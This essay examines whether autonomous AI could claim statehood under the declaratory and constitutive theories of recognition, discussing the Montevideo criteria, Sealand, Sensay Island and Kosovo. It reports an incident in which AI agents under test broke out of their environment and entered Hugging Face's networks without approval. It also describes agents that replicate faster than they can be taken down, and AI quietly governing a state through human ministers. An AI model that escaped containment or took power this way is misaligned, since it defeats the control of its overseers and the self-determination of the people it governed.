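# Declaratory and constitutive theories of recognition, applied to autonomous AI

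## What recognition is, and two theories of what it does

In international law, recognition is an act by which one state accepts another entity as a state, or an authority as a state's government, with the legal consequences that follow. No world authority certifies new states. Each existing state decides for itself whether to recognize a new one, often for reasons that have little to do with law, and these decisions can conflict.

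Lawyers have argued for well over a century about what recognition does. On the declaratory theory, a state exists once it meets certain factual criteria, and recognition only acknowledges this. On the constitutive theory, an entity becomes a state in law only through recognition by existing states. The dispute is about international legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law. States have it in full, and some other bodies, such as the United Nations, have it in part.

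The dispute has so far concerned human communities, but it may extend to autonomous AI, meaning an AI system that sustains and directs its own operation, including paying for its computing, without continuing human control. Suppose such a system came to control a place or an administration and asked for the standing that goes with that control. If the declaratory theory is right, the system might acquire that standing through its own success, whatever anyone thought of it, whereas if the constitutive theory is right, existing states can refuse it, and the effects of a refusal then matter.

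### Recognising a state and recognising a government

Crawford (2019), in *Recognition of states and governments*, distinguishes two kinds of recognition. A government may accept that an entity is a state, or that a particular authority is established and entitled to represent a state for all international purposes. The state is the legal person, and the government acts on its behalf, so the state continues to exist after a coup. Other countries may refuse to deal with the new rulers, but the state keeps title to its territory. The absence of any recognised state in some part of the world is potentially more serious because it could create a legal vacuum.

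The classic example is Costa Rica, where Federico Tinoco took power in 1917 and ruled for about thirty months. The United States refused to recognise his government because of how it had come to power. Lauterpacht, in *Recognition of States in International Law* (1944), quotes a memorandum in which Secretary of State Robert Lansing explained the consequences to President Wilson. In Washington's view, the Tinoco government did not legally exist, so it could not have declared war on Germany, and the United States could not sign the Treaty of Versailles with Costa Rica. Lansing accepted that Costa Rica was a state but objected that it had no lawful government.

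Britain had not recognised Tinoco either, but after his fall it still brought claims against Costa Rica based on concessions he had granted. William Howard Taft, the American Chief Justice, decided the case as arbitrator in 1923. He held that Tinoco had headed the government of Costa Rica because he had controlled the country. Taft treated non-recognition as evidence that usually suggests a regime lacks independence and control, but he gave it less weight when the refusing states had judged the regime's origins without inquiring into its control.

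Some states have since tried to give up recognising governments. Britain announced in 1980 that it would no longer do so, partly because people took recognition for approval. It would base its dealings with a new regime on whether the regime could exercise effective control of the territory by itself and seemed likely to go on doing so. The practice has not been consistent. As Crawford notes, during the Libyan civil war Britain certified that the rebel National Transitional Council was the legitimate government of Libya, and the certificate gave the council access to Libyan accounts that Muammar Gaddafi had controlled at English banks.

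Recognition need not be explicit. A bilateral treaty or the formal opening of diplomatic relations implies it, whereas negotiations or attendance at the same conference do not. Refusals are harder to interpret. Crawford reports a classification by the lawyer Colin Warbrick of five things a bare statement of non-recognition can mean. The government may be taking no view. It may accept that the entity is legally a state but withhold recognition for political reasons. It may think recognition premature or unlawful because the entity falls short of statehood. It may consider recognition forbidden by some other obligation under customary law, or by one under a treaty or a UN Security Council decision. Only the third meaning denies that the entity is a state, so a count of refusals is not very informative without the reasons for them.

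### The declaratory theory

Lawyers usually cite the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty between American states. Its Article 1 lists four qualifications for statehood, the Montevideo criteria: a permanent population, a defined territory, government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Recognition is not on the list, and Article 3 provides that "the political existence of the state is independent of recognition by the other states." Article 3 also gives an unrecognised state the right to defend itself, legislate, and organise its administration and courts. Under Article 6, recognition "merely signifies" that the recognising state accepts the other's personality, with the rights and duties that international law attaches to it.

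A constitutive theorist can accept the first sentence of Article 3, that a state's *political* existence is independent of recognition. Constitutive theorists held that recognition creates a state's legal personality. Students often learn that these theorists thought recognition creates the state itself, but Kilibarda (2024), in *Recognition of States in International Law*, knows of no writer who held this. Constitutive theorists disagree with the next sentence of Article 3, which gives rights to the unrecognised state, because an entity with rights under international law is already a legal person.

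The declaratory theory rests on the idea of effectiveness, meaning actual control of territory and people, whatever its legality. But the best argument for it is that rejecting it has consequences hardly any government accepts. If an unrecognised community had no existence in law, a neighbour that withheld recognition could invade or annex it without wronging anyone, and the community could attack the neighbour without breaking any rule that bound it. Arab governments that deny Israel recognition have long accused it of violating humanitarian and human rights law, an accusation that makes no sense against an entity without duties. Crawford observes that few people thought those governments were free to treat Israel as a non-entity. Chen, whose book on recognition defends the declaratory theory, argued that a consistent constitutive theory ultimately denies that international law is obligatory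 at all, because it makes each state the source of the rights and duties that are supposed to bind it.

Judicial support for the declaratory theory is thinner than its dominance would suggest. Crawford reads the International Court of Justice as having accepted the theory "at least tacitly" in the *Bosnian Genocide* case. Yugoslavia had objected that the court could not hear Bosnia's claim because the two had not recognised each other at the time of the events. The court dismissed the objection because they had since done so in the Dayton peace agreement, so any defect was procedural. The ruling leaves open how the court would have decided without Dayton. The arbitrators who advised on the break-up of Yugoslavia stated more directly, in their first opinion, that the effects of recognition are purely declaratory.

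The standard objection to the declaratory theory is that other states treat some effective entities as non-states. Southern Rhodesia had a population, a territory and a working government when its white minority declared independence in 1965. The Security Council called on all states not to recognise it, and none did. A defender of the theory can reply that Rhodesia was a state that the rest of the world boycotted, but governments did not speak of it as a state at all. The alternative is to say that Rhodesia failed some further test, but then the Montevideo criteria are incomplete and someone has to say what is missing. Crawford rejects the constitutive theory, but he concedes that it is of little practical value to assert that Taiwan or Somaliland is a state if nobody will deal with it as one.

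### The constitutive theory

Eighteenth-century writers who treated statehood as a simple fact wanted to explain what independence was. The constitutive theory began, on Kilibarda's account, when their successors in the second half of the nineteenth century tried to explain how a body of law that had grown up among Christian European states came to cover other states. The Ottoman Empire was plainly a state long before the 1856 Treaty of Paris, yet lawyers of the period commonly wrote that the treaty had admitted it to the legal community. They saw no contradiction in a state existing outside international law.

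This way of thinking was also used to justify discrimination. *A Conceptual History of Recognition in British International Legal Thought* traces how the Scottish jurist James Lorimer, writing in the 1870s and 1880s, made Christianity and "civilisation" conditions of recognition in order to resist its extension to the Ottoman Empire, Japan and China. In a treatise of 1905, which he revised as *International Law* (1912), the German-born jurist Lassa Oppenheim instead required only acceptance by the current members of the society of states, on whatever basis they chose. The doctrine itself no longer ranked civilisations, but existing members were still free to do so.

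Oppenheim's version fits well with the form of legal positivism that holds that a state's obligations come only from its own will. On that view, the founding of a new country can't impose new duties on France unless France agrees to them, which it does by recognizing the country. The argument depends on this view of obligation, which few lawyers now accept without qualification.

Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist, found a better one. In *Recognition in International Law* (1941) he traced much of the confusion to the use of one term for two entirely different acts. One is political: a government declares itself willing to have relations with a state, which presupposes that the state is already there. The other is legal, and consists in establishing that a community meets the conditions that international law sets for statehood. Kelsen's constitutive thesis concerns the legal act alone, and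 one can set out the reasoning in four steps:

1. International law gives rights and duties to communities that meet its conditions of statehood.
2. A fact has legal consequences only once a competent authority has established it, much as a court must find that the accused stole before it can impose the penalty for theft.
3. International law has no central organ with authority to establish that a community is a state.
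4. So each existing state must establish it for itself, and until it does so the community does not exist in law in relation to that state.

This seems to be the strongest case for the theory, because it rests on the need for somebody to decide rather than on whim or consent. Lauterpacht disagreed with Kelsen about much else, but he accepted the third step and thought that existing states had to decide because there was no better alternative. The second step is the doubtful one. A thief is obliged to return stolen goods to their owner before any court convicts him. The conviction settles a dispute and permits punishment, but it does not create that obligation. If statehood is like the obligation, recognition by existing states may be indispensable as proof of statehood without creating it.

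Step 4 also leads to what critics call the relativity problem, that one entity is a state for those who recognise it and not a state for the rest. Kelsen accepted this result, but Lauterpacht called it a "grotesque spectacle". Crawford also asks how many states must recognise an entity, and whether recognition counts if it rests on ignorance of the facts. There is also an objection of principle, that a state cannot by its own judgment remove a competence that international law has given to another.

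Some writers have tried to defend the constitutive theory by making recognition collective, so that a state comes fully into being when it joins the United Nations, or at least when the UN calls for its recognition. But the two Koreas declared independence some 43 years before they were admitted, and it is hard to believe that neither was a state in the meantime. Article 4 of the UN Charter also makes statehood a condition of membership, so membership can hardly produce it.

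### Attempts to combine the two

Lauterpacht, a professor at Cambridge, thought both camps were wrong to treat recognition as a matter of policy. He found the declaratory writers less consistent, because they gave a new state many of the rights that follow from recognition but denied it any right to be recognised. He argued in the 1944 article, and at greater length in a 1947 book, that existing states have a legal duty to recognise a community that meets the conditions of statehood. In doing so, they act as organs of international law and may not consider only their own interests. In his view, recognition declares a fact and also creates the rights and duties of full statehood between the recognising state and the new one.

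Lauterpacht cited premature recognition as evidence. Almost all lawyers agreed that a state commits a wrong if it recognises a rebel province while the parent state is still fighting with some prospect of success. John Quincy Adams, as US Secretary of State, had said this in 1823 about Spain's American colonies, even though American sympathies lay with the colonies. So the law did govern recognition in at least one respect, and Lauterpacht thought it intolerable that it should govern only that one. He compared this with the old law of war, under which a state had to respect its neighbour's territory, independence and even dignity, but could free itself from all these duties by declaring war.

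A rule against premature recognition protects the parent state. It does not imply that the newcomer has any claim of its own, just as a ban on selling stolen goods gives no shopper a right to buy honest ones. Lauterpacht's contemporaries mostly attacked him on the facts. *Critical Remarks on Lauterpacht's Recognition in International Law*, a review by Josef Kunz, praised the book but called its principal thesis "entirely untenable" as a statement of existing law. A memorandum in *Some Thoughts About Recognition* said more mildly that states might think it desirable to follow legal principles, but that their practice showed they still regarded recognition as essentially a political decision.

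Crawford also finds a logical difficulty in Lauterpacht's theory. A duty to recognise would seem to be owed to the unrecognised community, but a community that is owed duties already has a legal existence. On that reading, Lauterpacht's theory is the declaratory theory in another form. Crawford still keeps part of it. No state has to announce recognition or send an ambassador, but a state that ignores the basic rules of international law in dealing with an entity that has the characteristics of a state does so at its own legal risk.

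In his longer work, *The Creation of States in International Law*, Crawford deals with cases such as Rhodesia by adding to the criteria for statehood. He makes independence central, so a puppet administration does not qualify merely because it controls territory. He also makes legality central, so an entity that owes its existence to a foreign invasion, or to the denial of a people's right to determine its own political status, is not a state, however effective its control. This explains, without relying on recognition, why Rhodesia was not a state, and it fits the separate duty not to recognise situations that arise from serious breaches of fundamental rules. But it also means that statehood is no longer a plain fact. Governments disagree about whether an entity came into being lawfully, so Lauterpacht's worry about who decides applies here too.

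Jure Vidmar, another international lawyer, argues that the effect of recognition depends on how the state was created. If the parent state consents to the separation, the new state does not need the approval of third parties, and their recognition acknowledges what has already happened. If a territory breaks away against the parent state's will, widespread recognition may help create the new state. On this view, neither theory fits every case, and it was a mistake in the old debate to look for one that did.

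Kilibarda doubts that lawyers will ever settle whether recognition creates statehood. He asks instead whether an entity's statehood is "opposable" to a given state, that is, whether it can be invoked against that state, legally obliging it to treat the entity as a state. He argues that general international law imposes no such obligation by default, so recognition is both necessary and sufficient to create it. Often, however, a special rule creates the obligation, and recognition is then only declaratory. For example, once Pakistan and Bangladesh both belonged to the United Nations, the UN Charter governed relations between them, so Pakistan could no longer deny Bangladesh's statehood, whether or not it had recognised Bangladesh individually. A people's right to self-determination may have a similar effect.

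The exceptions cover most new states today, so in practice Kilibarda's theory often gives the same answer as the declaratory theory. The two differ over an entity that has broken away without its parent's consent, has no seat in the United Nations or a similar body, and has no entitlement to independence under the right of self-determination. Under Kilibarda's theory, such an entity can invoke its statehood only against those that have recognised it, however firmly it controls its territory. He accepts the relativity problem as a feature of the law but confines it to this small class of cases. He admits that the law gives no sure answer, for example, on how to classify a war between two states when one cannot invoke its statehood against the other.

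### Autonomous AI and its three possible claims

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the most usable definition of an autonomous AI. They describe a persistent system that acquires and allocates the resources it needs to keep running, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It must have four properties:

- Operational independence: it carries out tasks without real-time human oversight.
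- Resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money and computing power to sustain itself without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself across different infrastructures, which makes it hard for any single actor to shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when its environment changes.

Qu and colleagues use "sovereign" to describe a system that can outlast its developer's control. The word has no legal meaning here, nor does it imply that the system chose its own purposes, since they limit their analysis to agents that pursue high-level goals set by a developer. They describe four levels on the way to sovereignty. At the first, a human sponsor pays the bills and can end the operation by revoking a password. The second begins when expected revenue covers operating cost (E[R] ≥ C<sub>op</sub>), which includes model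 use, tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. An agent at this level still depends on a particular host. It reaches the third level when it can set up new copies faster than others take them down (λ<sub>spawn</sub> > λ<sub>takedown</sub>), and the fourth when it can also revise its own code and strategies reliably enough to survive changes in markets and platform rules.

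In April 2026 Qu and colleagues knew of no system at the fourth level. Their main evidence was the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects such as 3D modelling and architectural design. One of the best agents succeeded 2.5% of the time. They also cited an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. No benchmark measured revenue and running costs together, so nobody could say whether such an agent made a profit. Small errors accumulated over long tasks, and attempts at self-improvement often damaged abilities the agent already had.

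The 2.5% is a 2025 result and a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their testing environment and entered the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human's knowledge or approval. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional classes these agents as rogue but not sovereign. Their weights, the numbers that make up the model, stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout, and the agents neither copied them nor looked for other computers to run on. The incident is strong evidence of operational independence but almost no evidence about resource autonomy or persistence, which the agents did not try to exercise. The essay also suggests that frontier systems "may well possess" all four properties already, but this is a judgment rather than a measurement, and the essay names no agent that has covered its own costs for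 any length of time.

A system could have all four properties while controlling only its own copies and its money. The requests it could plausibly make of existing states depend on what else it controls, and there are three main possibilities.

An AI without territory runs on rented or scattered computers and governs no land or people. It has no country for states to recognise, so it would be claiming some other status in international law, perhaps the partial legal personality of an international organisation.

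An AI with its own territory controls a place and claims it as a new state. The place might be an island with a small population or a region that has broken away from its parent state. The AI is asking for recognition of a state, so the declaratory and constitutive theories apply directly.

If an AI governed a state that others already recognise, nobody would have to decide whether the state exists, just as Taft did not have to decide whether Costa Rica existed. The dispute would be over who may act for the state, and over the embassies, treaty rights and foreign bank accounts it already has.

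## An autonomous AI tested against the criteria of statehood

A claimant to statehood must meet the four Montevideo criteria and, according to Crawford, must also be independent and have come into being lawfully. All six requirements grew out of disputes over human communities, so applying them to software involves some argument by analogy. Promoters have announced two AI "countries", and in 1978 a German court rejected the claim that a North Sea platform was a state, for reasons relevant to both.

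### Permanent population

International law sets no minimum population for a state. Kumar (2024), in *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, points out that other states accept both China, with 1.4 billion people, and Vatican City, with about 1,000. The population need not stay in one place either. In its 1975 *Western Sahara* opinion, the International Court of Justice counted nomadic tribes with rights in the land as a population.

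The Administrative Court of Cologne came closer to explaining what a population is. Hobbs and Williams's *Micronations and the Search for Sovereignty* recounts that on 2 September 1967 Roy Bates, a former British army major, declared himself ruler of the Principality of Sealand, whose entire territory was a disused naval installation off the English coast. A German later received a document granting him Sealand citizenship. The law report *In Re Duchy of Sealand* (2021) lists among the issues whether a German loses his nationality by voluntarily acquiring another, and the answer here depended on whether Sealand was a state. Quimbee's case summary, *In re Duchy of Sealand*, puts the platform's inhabitants at 106, including 30 to 40 permanent residents.

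The court found that they were not a "people" because they had no communal life. In the passage Wikipedia quotes, it reasoned that a state must maintain an essentially permanent life in common, not just promote "a loose association aimed at the furtherance of common hobbies and interests".

People who register online as "e-residents" of a would-be state but live elsewhere fail this test almost by definition. They share an interest, but they rely on the countries where they live for schools, courts and police. If an AI hired technicians to look after its machines, they would at least be present, but they would come for a job and go home when the contract ended.

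Vatican City is an awkward precedent because almost everyone who lives there works for the Church. Law and Other Things' *Breaking the Conventional Chains of Statehood Through Blockchain* compares it to decentralised autonomous organisations, which their members run through coded rules on a shared digital ledger. It argues that if Vatican City qualifies as a state although Italy does much of its administration, an organisation whose digital members do all of its work should qualify too. But Vatican City's status rests on a 1929 treaty in which Italy, whose territory surrounds it, accepted its sovereignty. The comparison therefore does little to support statehood for an AI with a few technicians and no such treaty.

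Copies of the program are a stranger candidate for a population. The Montevideo Convention does not specify human beings, presumably because nobody in 1933 thought it necessary. Oppenheim's definition, which Kumar quotes, refers to "individuals of both sexes" who live together as a community, so it plainly presupposes humans. One could reply that this is a historical accident, and that if some AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, a settled community of them might deserve the same protection.

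Even so, an operator with enough computers can start ten thousand copies of an AI in an afternoon and delete them by the evening, which has no human counterpart. If copies counted, any claimant able to pay for the computing could meet the population criterion, and it would no longer distinguish a community from anything else. Copies that move from host to host also lack the tie to particular land that the Saharan nomads had. So in practice, an AI can probably meet the criterion only by governing people who already live somewhere.

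### Defined territory

A new state needs some land, but its borders can be unsettled. Kumar notes that many governments recognised Albania although its frontiers remained undefined for a long time.

Sealand's platform covered 1,300 square metres and stood on concrete pillars on the seabed, eight nautical miles from the coast. The Cologne court held that this was not territory because it was not "a natural segment of the Earth's surface". As a domestic ruling, the decision binds no other country. Lyon, who argues in the *Emory International Law Review* for recognising Sealand, expects the law to become more flexible as the planet changes. He tries to answer the objections that the platform is man-made, that it lacks a recognisable citizenry, and that it stands in what is now England's territorial sea. Requiring territory to be natural may well be too strict, given how much of the Netherlands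 engineers have reclaimed from the water. But that reclamation enlarged a state that already had land, and Sealand had only its platform.

In autumn 2023, an AI company called Del Complex appeared to try the same route. In the week that President Biden issued an executive order requiring firms to report the training of powerful AI models, it announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster, a barge in international waters carrying 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It described the barge as a "sovereign nation state" with its own security forces. The announcement drew more than 2.2 million views, and several websites reported it as fact.

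The barge did not exist. Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* pointed out that Del Complex called itself an "alternate reality corporation", sold clothing and digital collectibles, and had a website full of apparently AI-generated pictures. Sterling Crispin, an artist and software developer who promoted the project, answered questions only in character as one of the company's researchers. Data Center Dynamics' *Solar powered AI barges loaded with GPUs proposed to bypass AI regulations* named Crispin as its creator and suggested it might be a kind of satire. The chips would have needed around 100 megawatts, far more than solar panels on a barge of that size could supply.

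The legal argument in this fiction is worth examining because a real company might use it. According to Pereira, in *The First $500M, 10,0000 GPU, AI Sovereign Territory*, Del Complex invoked the Montevideo Convention and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Security forces and staff were to be the permanent population, and each barge would have a charter that its operators and their corporate partners could amend. The staff would have been in the same position as the hired technicians, and a charter that business partners can rewrite is more like a company's articles than a constitution. The law of the sea does not help either, because a ship on the high seas comes under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and an artificial installation has neither the status of an island nor a territorial sea.

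An AI without territory has an even weaker case, since its rented computers stand on land that belongs to existing states. The article in Law and Other Things suggests that blockchain addresses could count as territory, and compares them to the separate meeting rooms of a video-conferencing service. An address distinguishes one organisation from another, but territory also marks where one state's power over people ends and another's begins. Everyone who uses a blockchain address is already in the territory of an existing state.

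### Government and foreign relations

The Åland Islands dispute produced a much stricter account of government than the Montevideo Convention, which lists "government" as a criterion without defining it. Sweden wanted the islanders to vote on whether to leave Finland, and in 1920 the League of Nations asked three jurists whether international law left the matter to Finland alone. Their answer depended partly on when Finland had become a state. Its parliament had assumed supreme power in November 1917, and by 10 January 1918 Soviet Russia, Sweden, France, Denmark and Norway had recognised the country.

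The three jurists found in the League of Nations' *Report of the International Committee of Jurists* (1920) that these recognitions did not by themselves prove that Finland was a sovereign state from then on. They gave less weight to recognition in wartime, especially from belligerents. They also considered conditions inside the country, where revolutionaries had dispersed the parliament and driven the government from the capital, and first Russian and then German troops had joined the civil war. They concluded that Finland had certainly not become a state until it had a stable political organisation, and public authorities strong enough to assert themselves throughout the country without foreign troops. This seemed to have begun in May 1918, when the civil war ended and foreign troops started to leave.

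Five recognitions had not been enough to make Finland a state, which is awkward for the constitutive theory. The Contemporary Review's *The Aaland Question* objected to the test itself, arguing that a short class war unrelated to Finland's independence could hardly deprive it of statehood. Later practice has sometimes been laxer. Other states recognised the Congo although it lacked an effective government, and Kumar describes a lower standard of effectiveness for former colonies. But colonial peoples had a right to independence, and in the Congo's case the departing ruler had agreed to it. An AI that broke away with part of a state's territory would have neither advantage, so other governments would probably hold it to the stricter test.

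A capable system might do fairly well on that test. The jurists were concerned with order, authority and foreign troops, and an AI that ran an island's courts, taxes and police through reliable local staff could satisfy them on all three. No treaty requires a government to consist of human beings. In *Western Sahara* the International Court of Justice found no rule requiring a state's structure to follow any particular pattern. One can object that the judges had in mind only structures made up of people and had no occasion to consider software. The point remains open, but opponents of an AI state would take a risk by resting their case on this objection.

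The remaining Montevideo criterion, the capacity to enter into relations with other states, requires more than the ability to communicate. A language model can already draft a treaty, and an AI government could appoint a human envoy to sign it. Kumar considers this criterion the most important, but notes that the United Nations and the European Union also have legal capacity and are not states. A state must also be free from anyone else's control over its foreign affairs, which makes the criterion hard to distinguish from independence.

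### Independence and legality

Independence does not require self-sufficiency. In Kumar's example, Austria remained independent between the world wars despite restrictions on its economic and military freedom, because those restrictions did not place it under another state's legal authority. Bosnia and Herzegovina is a state even though an international High Representative oversees its peace settlement.

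An AI could therefore buy electricity and chips from abroad without losing its independence. But if it ran on computers in a foreign data centre, the host state would have jurisdiction over those machines and could order their seizure, which would give that state legal power over the government itself. A developer that can still retrain the model or revoke its passwords has similar control. Lack of independence also counted against South Africa's Bantustans, which almost no one recognised.

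An agent's ability to spread across different infrastructures, which Qu and colleagues count towards its "sovereignty", makes legal independence harder to achieve, because each new host country adds another government with authority over part of the system. To be legally independent, an AI would have to run mainly on computers inside the territory it governed, which would also make them easier for an attacker to find.

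Legality concerns how the new entity arose. The League of Nations jurists held that part of a people has no right to leave a state merely because it wants to, and that the state normally decides whether to let it go. They also accepted that the ordinary rules largely do not apply to situations created by wars and revolutions until a new order has settled, so a state can arise without anyone's permission. Later law narrowed this exception. On Crawford's account, Southern Rhodesia was not a state, because its white minority had denied the majority self-determination.

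An AI that imposed itself on a population would face much the same objection. It would need those people in order to claim statehood at all, but their right to self-determination can defeat the claim. International law accepts many established states whose people have no real say in how they live, but it is stricter about the creation of new ones. An AI would have trouble showing that the inhabitants had chosen rule by software if they had no way to reject it.

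### Sensay Island

Sensay Island is the closest thing so far to a real attempt at an AI-governed state. In 2025 Dan Thomson, founder of the British AI company Sensay, named an island in the Philippine province of Palawan after his company and announced that AI would govern it. Tech.eu's *Can algorithms rule better than humans?* gives its area as about 3.4 square kilometres. The island's website, which NDTV quotes, calls it a "sovereign micronation".

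Its cabinet consists of 17 chatbots that imitate historical figures, with Marcus Aurelius as president, Winston Churchill as prime minister and Sun Tzu as defence minister. Under the plan, e-residents submit proposals, and the chatbots argue about them, review one another's arguments and vote. To Vima also describes a Human Override Assembly, in which nine elected residents can overturn the council's decisions.

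The island's only inhabitant is a groundskeeper, so at least eight of the assembly's nine members would have to come from elsewhere. Thomson told McBride in *He declared a new country governed by AI* that about 12,000 people have registered an interest in residency. But he expects e-residents to make up most of the "population" and has room for only about 30 villas, mainly for visitors. The Cologne court's objection to Sealand applies more strongly here, because Sealand had a few dozen permanent residents.

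The island is natural land, so it avoids the objection that Sealand's platform is artificial, but it belongs to the Philippines. Thomson says he has a lease and development rights, but he did not respond when McBride asked him to confirm the documents. Even a valid lease would not help his claim, because it would be a private right under Philippine law, and relying on it means accepting that this law applies to the island.

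The council does not do much governing either. Humans have to carry out its decisions, and Thomson admits it is difficult to find an impartial person willing to follow every one exactly. He hopes the council will eventually use bank cards and cryptocurrency wallets to hire its own workers. It would then be closer to an autonomous AI in Qu and colleagues' sense, but any company can pay contractors, and doing so confers no public authority.

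Sensay Island is not a state under either theory, because it doesn't meet the factual criteria for statehood and has not been recognized. Thomson's stated aims are more modest than the website suggests. He told Tech.eu that he wanted to show governments that AI could serve them as a think tank or advisory body.

### States that lose an element after they exist

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion on climate change that might seem to loosen the criteria for statehood. Rising seas threaten to submerge some island states entirely. In paragraph 363 the Court took the view, without giving reasons, that an existing state that lost one of its constituent elements would not automatically stop being a state.

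Verfassungsblog's *Statehood in the Climate Crisis* (2025) distinguishes two readings of the Court's sentence. In the narrow reading, the Court merely restated the rule that a state survives military occupation or the collapse of its government. In the broad reading, it accepted that a state can survive the permanent loss of its land and the dispersal of its people. The sentence does not mention the sea, which favours the narrow reading. But it comes directly after a summary of arguments about submerged islands, and Judge Tomka had no doubt that the Court had such islands in mind. He disapproved because he considered statehood virtually inseparable from a land and a people.

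Even the broad reading does not help a new claimant. The Court was describing states that already exist, and the rule excuses the loss of elements that an AI without territory has never had. The closest precedent for a sovereign without land has the same limit. As Verfassungsblog's *Is Montevideo Sinking?* (2025) notes, the Order of Malta lost Malta more than 200 years ago but still maintains embassies, issues diplomatic passports and concludes treaties. However, the Order is not a state, and it kept a standing it had before it lost the island. An AI might obtain some comparable status, but existing states would have to grant it.

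State continuity would be an obstacle for an AI that seized territory. The parent state would continue to exist and keep its title to the lost region, as an occupied country does, so the AI would face a rival claim from the start.

The rule might also matter less directly. Tuvalu, which expects to lose most of its land, is exploring a blockchain-based identity system to keep its citizens connected wherever they live. A government that had lost its land would need another country's agreement to operate on its territory, and somewhere to put its servers. If it came to depend on an AI to run its remaining administration, the AI would be managing a recognised state with no land. But the statehood would be Tuvalu's, and the AI would have done nothing to create it.

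### An AI that governs an existing state

The same is true of an AI that takes over an existing country, whether by a coup, through legislation, or because officials gradually delegate all their decisions to it. In each case the country keeps its population, its territory, its treaties and its seat at the United Nations.

Neither theory of state recognition gives other governments a way to respond to an AI that takes over an existing country, because there is no new statehood to refuse. On the declaratory theory, the country met the criteria for statehood before the AI took over. On the constitutive theory, other states have already recognised the country, and they recognised the state rather than whoever ruled it at the time.

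A state survives the loss of effective government and even foreign occupation. The narrow reading of paragraph 363 therefore already covers a country under an AI, even if the country arguably no longer has a government in the proper sense, or has lost its independence because a foreign company controls the system.

Other countries could decline to recognise the AI as the government, as the United States did with Tinoco, but the country would still be responsible for what the AI did in its name. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice repeated the well-established rule that the conduct of any organ of a state is an act of that state. If a country's law made an AI one of its organs, any treaty breach by the AI would be a breach by the country. The country's responsibility is less certain after a coup, although the rules of state responsibility attribute the acts of a successful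 insurrection to the state it takes over, and a court could extend them to an AI by analogy.

The AI might govern without presenting itself as the government. Human ministers could stay in office and sign whatever the system drafted, much as people on Sensay Island are meant to carry out the council's decisions. Foreign governments would then see the same officials as before and have no change of government to recognise or refuse.

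Measured against all six requirements, the three kinds of claimant compare as follows.

| Requirement | AI without territory | AI with its own territory | AI governing an existing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent population | No: copies, contractors and e-residents are not a settled community | Yes, if a community already lives there | The state already has one |
| Defined territory | No: its computers stand on other states' land | Yes, if it controls natural land, though the parent state may keep title; a platform or barge would probably fail | The state already has one |
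| Government | No: it governs nobody | Possibly, if it keeps order without foreign troops; no clear rule demands human rulers | The state survives even if other countries reject the AI as its government |
| Capacity to enter into relations with other states | Only so far as existing states grant it | Possibly, if no outsider controls its foreign affairs | The state has it, though others may refuse to deal with the AI |
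| Independence | Doubtful: every host country has authority over part of the system | Only if it runs mainly on local computers and no outside developer can alter it | The state survives foreign control, as it would survive occupation |
| Legality | Does not arise, because there is no new state | Fails if control came from invasion or denies the inhabitants self-determination | A coup may taint the AI's claim to govern, but the state continues |

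## Kosovo, Palestine and Somaliland, recognised by some states only

If an AI governed an island well enough to pass all six tests of statehood, each government would still decide for itself whether to recognise the island. Some might do so within weeks, while others might never do so. On the constitutive theory, the island would then be a state for the first group but not for the second. Kosovo, Palestine and Somaliland have faced this kind of disagreement for years, so they are a good test of how serious the relativity problem is in practice.

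### The relativity problem and Kelsen's reply

Lauterpacht thought this relativity reflected badly on international law, and he rejected attempts to explain it away by analogy with private law or philosophical relativism. He blamed it on the lack of a central body that could decide for everyone, and he wanted states to move towards recognising newcomers collectively.

Kelsen did not see partial recognition as a problem, because on his account a state exists legally only in its relations with other states. Much of ordinary law is relative in the same way. A contract generally binds only the people who made it, and one country's courts can treat a couple as married while another's treat them as single. One country might likewise grant an AI legal personality under its own law while its neighbour refused.

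The comparison with marriage is fair, but it also shows a problem with treating statehood as relative. Courts have rules for deciding which country's law governs a marriage, but governments have no such rules for deciding whose view of a disputed territory applies when, say, a patrol boat from that territory stops a foreign ship. Bertamini (2024), a legal researcher in Bochum, argues that states have reason to observe international law because it makes their relations stable and predictable, and that this benefit is at risk if nobody can say for certain who the law's subjects are. He also objects that relativity makes a people's self-determination depend on other governments' political or religious calculations. This objection has less force when the claimant is an AI, since refusing recognition might protect the inhabitants' self-determination.

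How much harm relativity does depends partly on the numbers, which stood roughly as follows in early December 2026.

| | Kosovo | Palestine | Somaliland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared independence | 2008 | 1988 | 1991 |
| UN members that recognise it | About 110 of 193 (57%) | About 157 (81%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Control of the territory it claims | Most of it | Limited, under Israeli occupation | Much of it, though it lost an eastern region in 2023 |
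| UN status | None | Observer state since 2012 | None |

### Kosovo and the 2010 opinion

Counts of the states that recognise Kosovo differ. About 110 UN members recognise it, and eight others have withdrawn their recognition. Its prime minister, Albin Kurti, claims more than 120 countries, according to a Bulgarian news report, Таралеж's *Курти настоя новото правителство на Сърбия да признае независимостта на Косово*. Adding the eight withdrawals and three non-UN members that recognise Kosovo (Taiwan, the Cook Islands and Niue) brings the total to about 121. The difference may therefore depend mainly on whether a state can withdraw recognition. The Montevideo Convention defines recognition as irrevocable, but governments still withdraw it.

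Kosovo had won no new recognitions in 2026 by early November, when Morina (2026), in *Politika e Jashtme*, listed Kenya, Sudan, Syria and the Bahamas as the most recent, all from 2025. Spain, Cyprus, Greece, Romania and Slovakia are the five European Union members that still refuse to recognise it. They usually cite respect for international law, but other governments have more practical reasons. Experts told Baftiu, in *A po bëhet mosnjohja e Kosovës aset diplomatik i Ukrainës?*, that the interests Ukraine shares with Serbia influence how Kyiv handles recognition.

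According to *The five EU countries that do not recognize Kosovo*, these countries keep up official contacts with Kosovo, and they did not block visa-free travel for its citizens or its access to EU economic incentives. But the EU and NATO admit new members only if all existing members agree, so a few refusals can keep Kosovo out of both. An AI state with the same support could trade and travel fairly widely, but it could not join any body that decides by unanimity.

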